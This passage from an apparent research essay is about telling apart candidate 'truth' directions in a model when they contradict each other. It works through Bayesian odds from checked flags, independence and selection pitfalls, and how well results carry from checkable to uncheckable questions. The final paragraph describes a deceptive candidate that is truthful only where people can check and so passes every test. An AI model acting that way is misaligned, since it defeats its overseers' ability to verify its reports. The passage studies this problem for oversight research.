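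Attempts to make a model abstain also work less well on confident errors. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models factual questions and shifted their activations in a direction associated with not knowing the answer. Abstention rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points on confident errors, where the model repeated the same wrong answer at least four times out of five. It rose by 18 to 44 points on uncertain errors, where the model seldom repeated the same wrong answer. The three models made 918 confident errors and 631 uncertain ones in total.

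A contradiction flag appears only when both candidates have high confidence, so the errors among flagged answers are mostly the kind that confidence-based methods miss. Confidence could still help to choose which flagged answers to check first, but it is a much weaker reason to release an answer that nobody will check.

### Using checked flags to choose between candidates

Checking a few flagged questions can recover their answers and also provide evidence about which candidate to trust on the others. This requires correct answers, unlike the test Burns proposed, which uses questions on which humans have no opinion. But it works even when both candidates are confident. Since the two give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, every completed check supports one of them.

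Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one candidate is right on 84% of flagged questions and the other on 16%, and that the developer does not know which is which. A check is 800/150, or about 5.3, times as likely to support candidate A if A is the better candidate than if B is. Starting from even odds, one check that supports A raises the odds that A is better to 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84%. If three checks all support A, the odds are 5.3 × 5.3 × 5.3, or about 150 to 1, a probability of 99.3%.

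When the checks are mixed, opposing results cancel. If *a* checks support A and *b* support B, the odds in favour of A are

5.3^(*a* − *b*)

Three checks all support the same candidate about 60% of the time. Otherwise they split two to one, and the odds are back at 5.3 to 1. The number of checks a developer needs depends heavily on how much the candidates' accuracies differ.

| Better candidate's accuracy on flagged questions | Odds after one check | Odds after three agreeing checks | Lead needed to pass 150 to 1 |
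|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 5.3 to 1 | 152 to 1 | 3 checks |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 6 checks |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 | 13 checks |

A real developer would have to estimate these accuracies from the same checks, so three agreeing results justify less confidence than the top row suggests.

Even the right candidate can give wrong answers. After three agreeing checks, the preferred candidate's answer to the next flagged question has about an 84% chance of being right. By the earlier decision rule, trusting that answer is better than abstaining if a false answer does less than about 5.2 times as much harm as a true one does good. Further checks can raise that limit only to 5.3.

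*Independent checks.* Multiplying the odds assumes that each check provides separate evidence. That assumption fails for three conjectures in the Erdős benchmark about how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. There is one conjecture for each of the three possible values, and a proof of one would settle all three. A developer who counted them as three checks would claim odds of 150 to 1 from evidence worth 5.3 to 1. Bloom otherwise chose problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another, which is a good rule for choosing flags to check. But a single technique might still solve several problems, which would make the candidates' successes related.

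The developer also has to choose the questions before knowing which ones the model can prove. Suppose the model tries to prove only candidate A's answers, and the developer counts only the proofs that pass. Every counted proof would support A, even if A were wrong on most flagged questions, because a failed proof attempt doesn't show that an answer is wrong. OpenAI's release has a similar gap, since the company did not say which of the 4,000 problems its agents failed to solve. A fairer test would draw flagged questions at random, look for a proof of either answer, and report how many questions remained unsettled.

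The assumption that checkable flags resemble uncheckable ones is harder to defend. Suppose the model-belief feature is right on 95% of the flags that a formal proof can settle but on only 40% of those that nobody can check. If the developer checked three flags, the model-belief feature would be right on all three about 86% of the time. The developer would then use it on the uncheckable flags, even though the human-belief feature would be right on 60% of them.

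There are reasons to expect such a difference. Questions about history or the distant future, unlike those in mathematics, may depend on facts that no one recorded. Results can fail to carry over even between closely related subjects. When Wang and colleagues combined questions from two medical benchmarks to set a threshold for answering, they could not guarantee an acceptable error rate at any threshold, because unanimous answers were wrong at different rates on the two benchmarks. They had to calibrate each benchmark separately using questions with known answers, which do not exist for flags without a known check.

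A developer can test part of the assumption by moving gradually from easier checks to harder ones. If a candidate does well on flags that Lean can settle, the developer can then test whether it does equally well on flags that experiments or specialists settle. A shrinking lead would be a warning against trusting the candidate further, while a steady lead would be encouraging but would still leave its performance untested on questions that no method can check.

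A deceptive candidate could pass all of these tests. If "what a misaligned AI system would say" is truthful wherever people can check, it will have the same record as the model-belief feature on checked flags. The checks would count against the human-belief feature but could not separate the other two. To help separate them, researchers could record the candidates' readings on questions that look uncheckable now and compare them with the answers if someone later finds a way to settle them. The 17 Erdős problems show that this can happen within months. But the comparison works only if the system cannot predict which questions people will later be able to check.
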